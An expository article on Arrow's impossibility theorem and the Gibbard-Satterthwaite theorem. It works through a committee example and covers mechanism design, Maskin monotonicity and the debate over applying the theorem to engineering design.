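# Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Design Specification: Choosing Which Axiom to Relax

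## What Arrow's theorem says

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how groups can turn their members' preferences into collective decisions. The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved it as a graduate student and published it in a 1950 article and a 1951 book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*. The theorem concerns rules that combine each person's ranking of some options into a single ranking for the group. The options can be candidates, public projects, ways of dividing income and work, or nearly anything else a group has to choose among. Arrow listed a few requirements for such a rule, each of which seems modest, and proved that no rule meets them all when there are three or more options.

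### Rankings, profiles and rules

Arrow's theorem concerns a group of n people and a set X of options. Each person i has a preference Rᵢ, where x Rᵢ y means that i likes x at least as much as y. Arrow assumed that each preference is complete, meaning that i can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that if x Rᵢ y and y Rᵢ z, then x Rᵢ z. Such a preference amounts to a ranking from better to worse, possibly with ties. If x Rᵢ y but not y Rᵢ x, then i strictly prefers x to y, written x Pᵢ y.

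A profile (R₁, …, Rₙ) lists each person's preferences. A social welfare function f assigns a collective preference R = f(R₁, …, Rₙ) to each profile it covers, and P denotes the strict part of R. Despite the name, the definition includes no measure of welfare. Any method of counting ranked ballots qualifies if it compares all the options rather than only naming a winner.

Rankings don't show how strongly voters feel. A voter who finds A marginally better than B submits the same ballot as one who dreads B. Arrow deliberately limited the input to rankings because he held, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), that comparisons of one person's utility with another's have no meaning, so a rule could make no proper use of them. The restriction to rankings is not one of the five axioms, but the theorem depends on it.

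### A committee of eleven

Suppose that eleven committee members must rank three options, A, B and C, and that their preferences fall into three blocs.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

Pairwise majority compares the options two at a time and puts x above y if more people strictly prefer x to y than y to x. Here A beats B by 7 to 4, because the two CAB voters side with the first bloc, and B beats C by 9 to 2. Yet C beats A by 6 to 5, because the second and third blocs both prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle, in which a majority prefers a specific alternative to whichever option the committee chooses. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785.

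Plurality ranks the options only by how many first places each has. A has 5, B has 4 and C has 2, so the ranking is ABC.

The Borda count, which takes its name from Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, uses the whole ballot. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to the first, 1 to the second and 0 to the third:

- A: 5 × 2 + 4 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 12
- B: 5 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 13
- C: 5 × 0 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8

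So the Borda ranking is BAC, with B first even though seven of the eleven voters prefer A to B. If C withdraws, each voter gives 1 point to their preferred remaining option and A wins by 7 to 4, so the presence of the last-placed option changes which of the other two comes first. When C is included, the four voters who prefer B to A rank C between them, so each gives B a two-point lead over A, eight in all. The seven who prefer A to B rank the two next to each other, so each gives A only a one-point lead, seven in all.

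### The five axioms

Arrow's requirements are usually called axioms, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) warns that the word can mislead. An axiom here is a precisely stated requirement on a rule. It has to be argued for on normative grounds and is not meant as a self-evident truth.

**Unrestricted domain.** The rule must work for every logically possible profile. In symbols, the domain of f contains every list (R₁, …, Rₙ) of rankings of X. Three options can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so three people can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles, and the committee of eleven can produce about 1.8 trillion. Arrow required this because people often have to choose a rule before they know what preferences it will have to handle. The axiom requires variety only in the preferences, so a rule built for three fixed options can satisfy it.

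**Social ordering** requires that, for every profile in the domain, the collective preference f(R₁, …, Rₙ) be complete and transitive. It therefore ranks the alternatives in X, possibly with ties, and never contains a cycle. Pairwise majority fails this condition at the committee's profile.

**Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers x to y (x Pᵢ y for every i), then the collective preference ranks x strictly above y (x P y). The condition does not apply if even one person disagrees or is indifferent. Pairwise majority and Borda satisfy it, but plurality does not. If all eleven members ranked the options ABC, B and C would tie with no first places each, even though everyone preferred B to C.

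**Independence of irrelevant alternatives** (IIA) requires the collective comparison of x and y to depend only on how individuals compare x and y. Formally, for any two profiles (R₁, …, Rₙ) and (R′₁, …, R′ₙ) in the domain, if Rᵢ and R′ᵢ agree about x and y for every i, then the collective preferences R and R′ must also agree about x and y.

Pairwise majority satisfies IIA by construction, since its ranking of x and y depends only on voters' preferences between x and y. Borda violates IIA. Suppose two of the four BCA voters switch to BAC. None of the eleven voters has changed their mind about A and B, yet A rises from 12 points to 14 while B stays at 13, so the collective ranking of A and B flips. Plurality also violates IIA. It originally ranks A above C by 5 first places to 2, but if the four BCA voters switch to CBA, C leads A by 6 to 5, even though nobody has changed their mind about A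 and C.

IIA constrains how a rule's results at different profiles relate to each other, so the outcome of a single election can never show that the rule violates it. IIA also lets the rule treat different pairs differently. For example, a committee could decide between A and B by simple majority but require a two-thirds majority to rank B above C.

Arrow motivated IIA with a candidate who dies after the voters have filed their lists. He argued that one should strike out the dead candidate's name and count what remains, because otherwise the result would depend on when the candidate died. He gave an example with three voters and four candidates, scored 4, 3, 2 and 1 from first place to last. Two voters rank them x, y, z, w and the third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins, but deleting y, whom all three voters place below x, produces a tie between x and z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of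 Philosophy notes that this story removes a candidate while the voters' rankings stay the same, whereas IIA keeps the options fixed and varies the rankings. C's withdrawal from the committee's ballot and the two voters' change of opinion about C are therefore separate tests, and Borda fails both. Whether a good rule should pass them has long been disputed.

**Non-dictatorship.** No one person's strict preferences always prevail. Formally, there is no person i such that, at every profile in the domain and for all x and y, x Pᵢ y implies x P y. This is a very weak condition. A weighted majority rule that gave one committee member nine votes and the other ten members one vote each would satisfy it, because the ten could together outvote the one.

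Arrow proved that if there are at least three options and finitely many people, no social welfare function satisfies unrestricted domain, social ordering, weak Pareto, IIA and non-dictatorship together. Equivalently, any rule that satisfies the first four has a dictator. The theorem does not extend to two options, because majority preferences cannot form a cycle there, and pairwise majority satisfies all five axioms whenever the group has at least two members.

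Many accounts list only four axioms because they build social ordering into the definition of a social welfare function, as Arrow did. Listing it separately makes clear that a designer might give it up. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, note that pairwise majority meets every axiom except transitivity. They also proved that any rule meeting the other four axioms produces, at some profile, a cycle running through all the options, so the rule cannot identify a best option there.

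The list of conditions has also changed over time. Instead of weak Pareto, the 1950 article had one condition that a rise in people's rankings should never count against an option, and another that no collective preference should be fixed in advance regardless of what people think. Together with IIA, these two conditions imply weak Pareto, which is simpler and has since become standard.

### What Arrow was asking

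In *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow* (Kelly, 1987), Arrow traced the problem to a summer he spent at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. Analysts there were applying game theory to relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. One of them, the philosopher Olaf Helmer, was uneasy because game theory defines payoffs by the utilities of individuals, and a country is not an individual. Arrow replied that economists had already dealt with this through the economist Abram Bergson's "social welfare function", and Helmer suggested that he write an explanation.

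Arrow started from individual rankings and tried to combine them by majority vote. He knew this could produce cycles, because he had run into them a few years earlier when he imagined a firm's shareholders voting on investments. So he tried other methods, almost certainly including the Borda count, and within a few weeks he had proved that none would work. He called the result an impossibility theorem, but it was published as a "possibility theorem" because his superior, Tjalling Koopmans, found the original name too pessimistic.

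Arrow's published question was more general than Helmer's. He observed that a single dictator, or a society bound by a religious code, can choose as consistently as a rational person does, and asked whether voting and markets, which combine many wills, could do the same. Consistency mattered to him for a practical reason. A community will face the same kind of choice repeatedly (his example was disarmament, cold war or hot war), and sometimes one of the options will be unavailable. With a collective ranking, it can choose the highest available option each time, which it can't do if its preferences form a cycle.

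### Reading the axioms as a specification

An engineer's specification lists the properties that a finished product must have. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can meet a specification containing all five axioms. A cleverer designer could not succeed, as one might with an ordinary unmet specification, because the proof covers every rule that fits the definition, including those nobody has thought of. A designer whose client asks for all five can only renegotiate the list. Relaxing an axiom means replacing it with a weaker requirement or dropping it, so that more rules qualify.

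Arrow read his own result in much this way. He wrote that the conditions "are of course value judgments and could be called into question", and after the proof he concluded that some of them had to be relaxed. He chose to drop the requirement that the rule work for a wide range of preferences. He kept the rest, though he conceded in a footnote that the demand for collective rationality was open to dispute.

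The political scientist William Riker took the theorem to show that democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is an incoherent illusion. But his conclusion also requires the premise that a genuine popular will must satisfy all five axioms, which the theorem does not support. Someone who thinks that where voters rank C is good evidence about how to rank A and B can accept the whole proof without losing faith in elections.

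Every group that uses a rule has made such a choice, knowingly or not. A committee that adopts the Borda count has accepted that its ranking of A and B may depend on how people rank C. If it adopts pairwise majority, it will sometimes have no ranking, and if it lets the chair decide, it has given up non-dictatorship. The theorem doesn't show that any of these losses is worse than another. It also doesn't show how often they will occur, because a rule violates unrestricted domain, social ordering or weak Pareto if it fails at just one of the 1.8 trillion profiles, and IIA if it fails at just one pair of profiles.

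## How the theorem came to bind designers of mechanisms

Arrow's axioms concern what a rule does with people's true preferences. A real committee has only its members' ballots, and members may fill them in dishonestly if they expect to gain by it. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard, a philosopher, and Mark Satterthwaite, an economist, proved that rules which never reward dishonesty are subject to much the same impossibility as the one Arrow found. Their theorem brought Arrow's result into mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for self-interested participants. These rules, called mechanisms, turn people's reports into an outcome, and sometimes payments.

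### Misreporting under the Borda count

Suppose the committee of eleven uses the Borda count to pick a winner. If everyone reports honestly, B wins with 13 points to A's 12 and C's 8. Now suppose two of the five ABC voters report ACB instead, ranking C, their least favourite, above B. This moves one point per voter from B to C, so the scores become A 12, B 11 and C 10, and their favourite, A, wins.

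One of them acting alone would only bring B level with A at 12 points, so the result would depend on the tie-breaking rule. If ties go to A, one liar is enough. If ties go to B, one liar is enough in a slightly different committee, where one of the five sincerely ranks the options ACB. Honest reports then produce a tie that B wins, but any of the four remaining ABC voters can make A win outright by reporting ACB. Under either rule, there is a profile at which a single person gains by lying.

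The trick can also backfire. If three of the four BCA voters report CBA while the two ABC voters report ACB, C wins with 13 points to A's 12 and B's 8. If the two ABC voters had reported honestly, A would have won with 12 points to C's 11. Their best ballot therefore depends on how the others vote, which they have to guess.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, observes that a group often needs only one option and has no use for a full ranking. A social choice function f assigns one chosen option to each profile. It is strategy-proof if no one can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Formally, for every profile, every person i and every false report R′ᵢ,

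f(R₁, …, Rᵢ, …, Rₙ) Rᵢ f(R₁, …, R′ᵢ, …, Rₙ).

Under a strategy-proof rule, honesty is what game theorists call a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any alternative whatever the others do. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, list some practical advantages of this. Participants need not work out what the others will do, and the designer need not understand their psychology beyond basic self-interest.

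People suspected that no voting rule could prevent strategic voting before anyone proved it. According to Vlek's seminar slides *Allan Gibbard* (2009), Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson wrote in 1961 that probably no procedure could rule out strategic voting, but they proved a similar result only for a class of majority games. In 1960, the economist William Vickrey had noted that a rule cannot be manipulated if it satisfies IIA and never makes an option do worse because people rank it higher. He conjectured that the converse was also true.

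In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved that a strategy-proof social choice function must be dictatorial if it accepts every logically possible profile and at least three options each win at some profile. Dictatorial means that one person always gets a favourite among the options that can win. Satterthwaite proved the same theorem independently in a 1973 doctoral thesis and published it in 1975.

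The condition about three options applies to options that can win, not to every option on the ballot. If the committee ignored C and decided between A and B by majority vote, the rule would be strategy-proof, because the only lie that could affect the result would be a vote for the option the member likes less. But C would lose even if all eleven members put it first.

Gibbard's own theorem covers ranked ballots and all other game forms, which are procedures without chance in which the outcome depends on what each person does. People might grade the options, distribute points or vote in several rounds. If everyone has a dominant strategy for every preference they could have, and at least three outcomes are possible, then some person can force any of those outcomes. Designers therefore can't avoid the problem by changing the ballot and have to change something else. Median rules rely on limited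 preferences, and Groves mechanisms rely on payments. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) considers lotteries.

### Deriving it from Arrow's theorem

Gibbard's proof turns a strategy-proof rule into one of Arrow's social welfare functions. The version below assumes that individuals' rankings have no ties and that every option can win, which shortens the argument without changing its idea. Arrow's theorem also holds when rankings have no ties.

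A strategy-proof rule f can be used to build a collective ranking. To compare x and y, we move both to the top of every ballot, keep each voter's order between them, and arrange all the other options below them in one fixed order. We then apply f to these altered ballots. If f picks x, the collective ranking puts x above y.

The argument relies mostly on one fact about strategy-proof rules. If changing a single voter's ballot changes the winner from a to b, the old ballot must have ranked a above b, and the new one must rank b above a. If the old ballot had ranked b above a, a voter who sincerely held that ranking would gain by submitting the new one. Likewise, if the new ballot ranked a above b, a voter who sincerely held that ranking would gain by submitting the old one. So an option can displace the winner only by overtaking it on the changed ballot. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that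 this property is equivalent to strategy-proofness for rules with a single winner.

The rest follows in six steps.

1. **A unanimous favourite wins.** Suppose everyone ranks x first. Since x can win, some other profile elects it. Start there and replace the ballots one at a time with those that rank x first. Nothing overtakes x on any of them, so x still wins at the end.
2. **The winner is one of the lifted options.** Suppose x and y are at the top of every ballot but z wins. Now raise x to first place on each ballot in turn. Both x and y were already above z, so nothing overtakes z and it continues to win. But everyone now ranks x first, which contradicts step 1. The same argument works when three options are at the top.
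3. **Weak Pareto.** If everyone prefers x to y, lifting the pair puts x first on every ballot, and x wins by step 1.
4. **IIA.** The altered ballots keep nothing of the originals except each voter's order between x and y, so nothing else can affect the comparison.
5. **Social ordering.** The construction compares every pair, so the collective ranking could fail only through a cycle. Suppose x is above y, y above z and z above x. Lift all three to the top of every ballot, and suppose x wins (the other two cases are alike). Now lower y to its place in the fixed order on each ballot. Nothing overtakes x, so x still wins. But these are the ballots that compare x with z, so x is above z, which contradicts the cycle.
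6. **The dictator.** Since f accepts every profile, the collective ranking satisfies Arrow's first four axioms and has a dictator, d. Suppose d ranks x first at some profile but f elects y. Lift x and y on every ballot. No option overtakes y, so y still wins and the collective ranking puts y above x. That contradicts d's power to impose a strict preference. So f always elects d's favourite.

The Borda count shows what happens when the rule is not strategy-proof. With three options, lifting a pair sends the remaining option to the bottom. At the committee's profile, A then beats B by 18 points to 15, B beats C by 20 to 13, and C beats A by 17 to 16, which is the majority cycle again. Steps 3 and 4 succeed for Borda but step 5 fails, which is enough to prove that somebody can manipulate the rule at some profile.

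In *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, Nipkow (2009) put two proofs of Arrow's theorem into a form that a computer can check and derived the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem as a corollary.

### What the two theorems share

Satterthwaite found that strategy-proof voting rules correspond to social welfare functions that satisfy IIA, citizens' sovereignty (no result is fixed in advance) and non-negative responsiveness (moving up in people's rankings never hurts an option). Eichinger (2009), in *Mark Allen Satterthwaite*, reports that Satterthwaite saw this as a new justification for Arrow's conditions. Someone unconvinced by Arrow's story of the dead candidate might still accept IIA for the sake of honest voting.

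That argument has some force, but it supports the conditions only together, not individually. It also applies less directly when the set of allowed preferences is restricted. Dasgupta and colleagues showed that, on a broad class of restricted domains, a strategy-proof rule always picks the best option according to some collective comparison of pairs, but that comparison need not be transitive. They had to add a further condition to recover Arrow's kind of ranking. That condition follows from strategy-proofness when the domain includes every strict ranking and every option can win.

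Other proofs show more directly how the two theorems are related. *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) proves both with a single step-by-step procedure, without deriving either from the other. Barberà, Moreno and Nicolò, in *Weak pairwise justifiability as a common root…*, identify one principle from which both follow under suitable qualifications.

Yet the theorems describe different difficulties. Arrow's is about combining preferences, so it would remain even if the committee knew every member's preferences. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's would disappear, because the committee could then apply its chosen rule without asking anybody. Their theorem also assumes neither IIA nor weak Pareto. The proof derives both properties for the ranking built from lifted pairs, and f itself need not produce any ranking.

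A designer can therefore escape one theorem and still face the other. A committee that gives up IIA and adopts Borda always gets a collective ranking, but its members can still gain by lying about their preferences. Dasgupta and Maskin characterise majority rule using strategy-proofness and IIA as separate axioms, along with the Pareto principle, equal treatment of voters and of options, and a decisive result.

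### From voting rules to mechanisms

Economists were already asking a similar question about markets and public projects. A planner may know which outcome is best for each set of preferences but not what people's preferences are. If people see how the planner will use their answers, they may distort them. Someone who wants a new road, for instance, can understate its value and leave others to pay. Leonid Hurwicz hinted at the problem in 1960 and named it "incentive compatibility" in 1972. Nath's *Game Theory and Algorithmic Mechanism Design* calls the field inverse game theory because the designer starts from the desired outcomes and looks for a game that produces them.

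Hurwicz showed that the difficulty arises even in a simple exchange of goods. Dasgupta and colleagues strengthened that result by dropping the requirement that trade leave nobody worse off. They proved that when two people divide fixed stocks of two goods, any strategy-proof rule that always reaches a Pareto-optimal division must be dictatorial. Since each person wants more of both goods, the dictator receives all of them.

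A mechanism gives each person i a set of possible messages Mᵢ and has a function g that turns every combination of messages into an outcome. In a direct mechanism, each message is a report of the person's preferences. The revelation principle makes it possible to prove that no mechanism can do a given job, even though there are endlessly many indirect ones, such as ascending auctions and multi-round votes. If some mechanism achieves a social choice function in dominant strategies, then a direct mechanism achieves it too, with honesty as a dominant strategy.

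Suppose each person with preference Rᵢ has a dominant strategy sᵢ(Rᵢ) in the original mechanism g. Suppose also that participants report their preferences to a clerk, who sends the messages sᵢ(Rᵢ) on their behalf. This arrangement is a direct mechanism, h(R₁, …, Rₙ) = g(s₁(R₁), …, sₙ(Rₙ)). A participant gains nothing by lying to the clerk, because a lie can only change the message the clerk sends, and no other message would serve the participant better than sᵢ(Rᵢ). So when a designer requires dominant strategies, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem limits elaborate mechanisms as much as simple ballots.

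The principle guarantees that honesty is a dominant strategy, but not that it is the only one. Dasgupta and colleagues constructed an example with two people, some of whose preferences include ties, in which the direct version also has dishonest dominant strategies. At one profile, these strategies can lead to an outcome that the social choice rule does not accept, while the original mechanism avoids that outcome. This cannot happen if preferences have no ties.

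Plott (1976), in *Axiomatic Social Choice Theory*, surveyed then-recent results for non-specialists and stressed that social choice theory and democratic theory share the same normative concerns. A designer can treat strategy-proofness as another requirement alongside weak Pareto and IIA, and weigh it against them.

### Settling for a weaker equilibrium

The requirement that no one gain from lying, whatever the others do, is demanding. A designer can relax it by asking only that each person do well against what the others are likely to do, or against what they actually do.

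Bayesian equilibrium applies when people are unsure of one another's preferences. Each person's strategy must maximise expected utility, given the others' strategies and that person's beliefs about their preferences. Arrow studied such mechanisms in 1977. The revelation principle still holds, but the designer now has to know what people believe. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that a rule makes honesty a Bayesian equilibrium under every possible set of beliefs only if it is strategy-proof. If lying would benefit someone when the others have certain preferences, that person will lie when sure that the others have them. Relaxing strategy-proofness to Bayesian equilibrium therefore helps only if the designer can rely on particular beliefs, perhaps drawn from published records of past preferences.

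In a Nash equilibrium, no one can gain by changing their own message while the others keep theirs. Requiring honesty to be a Nash equilibrium at every profile is equivalent to requiring strategy-proofness. Any ballots the others might cast would be their honest ballots at some profile, so honesty must be a best reply to all of them. To gain anything from Nash equilibrium, the designer has to use an indirect mechanism and stop requiring honest reports.

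The economist Eric Maskin worked out what such mechanisms can achieve in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, which circulated from 1977 and was published as Maskin (1999). In that paper, the social choice rule F may name several acceptable options at a profile. A mechanism implements F if its Nash equilibria produce all of those options and no others.

The central condition is now called Maskin monotonicity. Suppose option a is acceptable at preference profile R, and preferences change to R′. If no option rises above a in anyone's ranking, then a must remain acceptable. In symbols, if a ∈ F(R), and a Rᵢ b implies a R′ᵢ b for all i and b, then a ∈ F(R′).

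Any rule that a mechanism implements must satisfy this condition. If certain messages form an equilibrium at R and produce a, nobody can get an option they prefer to a by changing only their own message. At R′ no option has overtaken a in anyone's ranking, so the same messages still form an equilibrium and a must still be acceptable. Borda fails this condition. In the earlier example, two voters switch from BCA to BAC, and A takes the lead even though B is still first on both ballots.

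With at least three people, monotonicity is also sufficient if the rule satisfies "no veto power", meaning that an option is acceptable whenever all but at most one person rank it first. One suitable mechanism asks each person to report everybody's preferences, an option and a whole number. If everyone reports the same set of preferences and the same option, and that option is acceptable under those preferences, it wins. If only one person disagrees, that person can obtain a different option only if, according to the preferences the others reported, it is no better for them than the agreed one. In all other cases, whoever names the highest number chooses the option.

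Suppose everyone agrees on a false profile that makes option *a* acceptable when it isn't. By monotonicity, some person truly prefers an option *b* to *a*, although the false profile ranks *b* no higher than *a* for that person. That person can dissent and get *b*, so the false agreement is not an equilibrium. The no-veto-power condition covers the equilibria in which people disagree. In these, all but at most one person could name a higher number and choose the option, so each of them must already be getting a favourite.

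This is demanding because participants must know one another's preferences. Dasgupta and colleagues warn that if participants instead reach an equilibrium by repeated adjustment, a sophisticated participant can steer the process. Still, Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and dominant strategy implementation*, describe the results as more encouraging than those for dominant strategies. For economies with public goods, which everyone shares, Theodore Groves and John Ledyard had constructed games in 1977 whose Nash equilibria are Pareto optimal.

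The gain depends on letting the rule accept more than one option. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that if F must name exactly one winner at every profile, allows all preferences and lets each of three or more options win at some profile, then only a dictatorial F can be implemented in Nash equilibrium. The Pareto rule avoids this by accepting every option unless everyone prefers some other option to it. It is monotonic and satisfies no veto power, so a mechanism can implement it. But at the committee's profile it accepts A, B and C, so the mechanism could deliver any of them.

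## Checking whether the theorem applies to a design problem

Before giving up any of Arrow's axioms, a designer should check that the problem meets the theorem's assumptions. Five questions cover most cases. If the answer to any is no, the theorem doesn't apply as stated, though a related result often does.

| Question | What fails if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Are there at least three options? | The theorem's condition on the number of options |
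| Does the group need a full ranking? | Social ordering |
| Does the rule use only rankings? | The definition of a social welfare function |
| Must one rule serve many profiles? | IIA, which then has nothing to compare |
| Could any profile really occur? | Unrestricted domain |

### Are there at least three options?

With two options Arrow's axioms are compatible, and a somewhat stronger set singles out one rule. In 1952 Kenneth May considered rules that return A, B or a tie for every possible combination of votes, where each voter can favour A, favour B or be indifferent. May proved that simple majority is the only such rule that satisfies three axioms:

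- **Anonymity.** If voters swap ballots with one another, the result stays the same.
- **Neutrality.** If every voter switches sides, the result switches too, and a tie stays a tie.
- **Positive responsiveness.** If an option is winning or tied, and one voter moves in its favour while the others stay put, that option wins.

The proof begins with anonymity, which implies that only the number of votes on each side matters. If the numbers are equal, they stay equal when everyone switches sides, so neutrality requires a tie. If A leads by k votes, there would be a tie if k of A's supporters were indifferent instead. When their votes are restored one at a time, the first makes A the winner, and A remains the winner as the rest are added.

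Requiring a two-thirds majority to change a committee's constitution violates neutrality, and giving the chair a casting vote violates anonymity.

A series of two-option votes can hide a choice among three or more options. If the committee of eleven votes on A against B and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with C against A, B wins. As long as members vote sincerely, whoever sets the order can pick the outcome.

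Majority answers to yes-or-no questions can also contradict each other when the questions are logically connected. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it. One judge accepts both claims, another accepts only the contract, and a third accepts only the breach. A majority accepts each claim, yet two of the three judges reject liability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the study of such cases to Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 work on courts, and notes that this study has since produced impossibility theorems closely related to Arrow's.

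### Does the group need a full ranking?

A group that needs only a winner doesn't need a social ordering. If it also wants strategy-proofness, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies. Neither that theorem nor Arrow's, as stated, covers an unordered shortlist, but someone still has to choose from the list.

Some groups need more than a winner without realising it. Suppose the committee uses the Borda count to fill a job and offers it to B, who declines. The Borda ranking was BAC, so A is next on the list. But if the members vote again on the two remaining candidates, C wins by 6 to 5. The committee could avoid such conflicts by requiring that its choice from any set of remaining candidates follow one collective ranking and depend only on how members rank those candidates. That requirement brings back social ordering and IIA. Arrow originally stated IIA in terms of choices from whatever options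 are available.

### Does the rule use only rankings?

Grades and utilities take a designer outside Arrow's framework, but finer measurement alone doesn't avoid the impossibility. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that it remains if the rule uses how strongly each person feels, measured on that person's own scale, but can't compare one person's scale with another's. If a member's scores of 0, 5 and 10 mean the same as 0, 50 and 100, adding up members' scores is arbitrary, because the choice between the two versions can change who wins. The designer needs some defensible way to compare scores between people. Even then, Gibbard's result about game forms limits strategy-proof procedures.

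### Must one rule serve many profiles?

Sometimes a designer knows everyone's preferences and has only one case to settle. Economists raised this possibility as an objection soon after Arrow's book appeared. Ian Little wrote in 1952 that if tastes changed we would have "a new world and a new order", and that the change in the order did not have to correspond to the change in tastes. Paul Samuelson used a similar argument to defend the social welfare functions he and Abram Bergson had developed, which rank social states for a given set of individual preferences, called a profile. He held that such a function has to produce a ranking for only one profile, which could be any profile.

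Sen and, later, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, thought the number of profiles was irrelevant. A function can cover every possible profile and still avoid Arrow's theorem if its results at different profiles don't have to be related. On this reading, Little and Samuelson were rejecting IIA.

In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Kemp and Ng, replied with impossibility theorems that need only one profile. They replaced IIA with single-profile neutrality, which requires that if everyone's preferences between x and y match their preferences between z and w, the collective ranking treats the two pairs alike. Feldman and Serrano present a simple argument for two people in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2008). Suppose person 1 ranks three of the options xyz and person 2 ranks them zxy. The argument also assumes strong Pareto,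 which requires one option to rank above another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other.

- If the collective ranking puts x above z, it sides with person 1 against person 2. By neutrality it must then side with person 1 in every disagreement. Strong Pareto settles the pairs on which person 2 agrees or is indifferent, so person 1 is a dictator.
- If it puts z above x, person 2 is a dictator for the same reason.
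- If x and z tie, y and z must also tie, because the two people disagree about them in the same way. By transitivity x and y then tie, even though both people prefer x to y.

The argument works only if the profile contains this mix of agreement and disagreement. For larger groups, Feldman and Serrano needed a stronger neutrality condition and a more diverse profile.

Samuelson attacked neutrality with an example about a box of 100 chocolates and two people who each want them all. If person 1 has the whole box, many people would think it better to give one chocolate to person 2. Under neutrality, that judgement means the collective ranking must match person 2's preference whenever the two disagree, so the best outcome is for person 2 to have all 100. Feldman and Serrano answer that society could reject the original judgement and treat every division as equally good. They add that majority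 voting is neutral, as is any other method that only counts who prefers what.

Their first answer gives up what Samuelson wanted, the ability to favour a more equal division. The point about majority voting is persuasive for elections, where a rule ought to treat candidates alike, but much weaker for chocolates or incomes, where it matters who already has more. So a designer with one known profile can reasonably reject neutrality when the options differ in ways that matter beyond people's preferences, but then has to say which differences count. The dictator is also less alarming here than in Arrow's theorem because, as Aanund Hylland pointed out, a dictator at a single profile may just be someone who happened to be on the winning side of every issue.

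According to *The Death of Welfare Economics*, a history of the controversy, Arrow maintained from the start that his theorem was devastating for Bergson and Samuelson's approach, though he seemed to soften this view in the early 1980s. Fleurbaey and Mongin criticise both sides but agree with Samuelson that welfare economics survived.

### Could any profile really occur?

Arrow accepted that unrestricted domain can be too strong a requirement. If people are dividing a pie and each cares only about their own slice, nobody will prefer a smaller slice, so the rule doesn't have to handle that preference. But excluding some preference profiles may not be enough to avoid the impossibility. A typical proof of an Arrow-style theorem needs preferences to be unrestricted over only three of the options, however limited they are over the rest. Strategy-proofness can also remain impossible, as it does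 when two selfish people must divide two goods efficiently.

The proof in D'Antoni (2024), *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, provides a more direct test. It gives a straightforward way to find, for any non-dictatorial rule, a profile that leads to a contradiction. A designer can then ask whether that profile could ever arise. For pairwise majority, the committee's own profile is enough.

Restricting the domain can also change what non-dictatorship means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a three-person committee that decides by majority vote. One member, Zelig, has no opinions and always copies the person in the nearest seat. His side always has at least two votes, so he counts as a dictator in Arrow's sense even though he only follows others. A designer who excludes profiles should check that non-dictatorship still rules out something objectionable.

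### Criteria in place of voters

Engineers often compare designs by scoring each one on criteria such as safety and cost, then adding up the scores. If the ranking of designs on each criterion is treated as one voter's ranking, the problem resembles Arrow's, and engineers have argued for decades about whether his theorem applies.

George Hazelrigg argued in 1996 that the theorem undermines several popular methods, including quality function deployment, which turns customers' wishes into design targets. He called these methods logically inconsistent and said that a group of customers has no aggregate satisfaction.

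In *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, Scott and Antonsson (1999) replied that the theorem has "only indirect application to engineering design". Engineers explicitly compare degrees of preference across criteria, which Arrow didn't allow between people. Scott and Antonsson also doubted that every preference profile could occur. Engineers nearly always want less of something, more of it or a value close to a target, so preferences are usually single-peaked, falling away on either side of a best point.

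Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, answers the point about single-peakedness with four designs, a to d, in order of increasing power:

| Criterion | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Weight | a, b, c, d |
| Power-to-weight ratio | c, b, d, a |
| Cost | d, a, b, c |

Each ranking is plausible, yet a beats b, b beats d and d beats a, each by two criteria to one. Single-peakedness prevents such cycles only when all the criteria are single-peaked along the same line. In Scott and Antonsson's observation, each criterion has its own line, so the observation doesn't support their conclusion.

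Maarten Franssen replied in 2005 that choosing by several criteria has the same structure as choosing by several people's preferences. The theorem therefore applies as much to one engineer with several criteria as to a team. Franssen acknowledged that criteria are seldom equally important, but this doesn't help his opponents, because non-dictatorship requires only that no single criterion always prevail.

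Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer (2013), in *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering*, observe that the parties were often discussing different problems. Hazelrigg was combining people's preferences, while Scott and Antonsson were combining the performances of designs, so both sides could be right about their own problem.

Hazelrigg's argument applies only when the inputs are people's preferences and those preferences can't be compared between people. Even then, it proves less than he claimed. A method that violates IIA may be open to criticism, but it can still be logically consistent, as the Borda count is. In *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, Dym, Wood and Scott (2002) showed that the pairwise comparison charts many designers use are equivalent to the Borda count, and they doubted that violating IIA does much practical harm.

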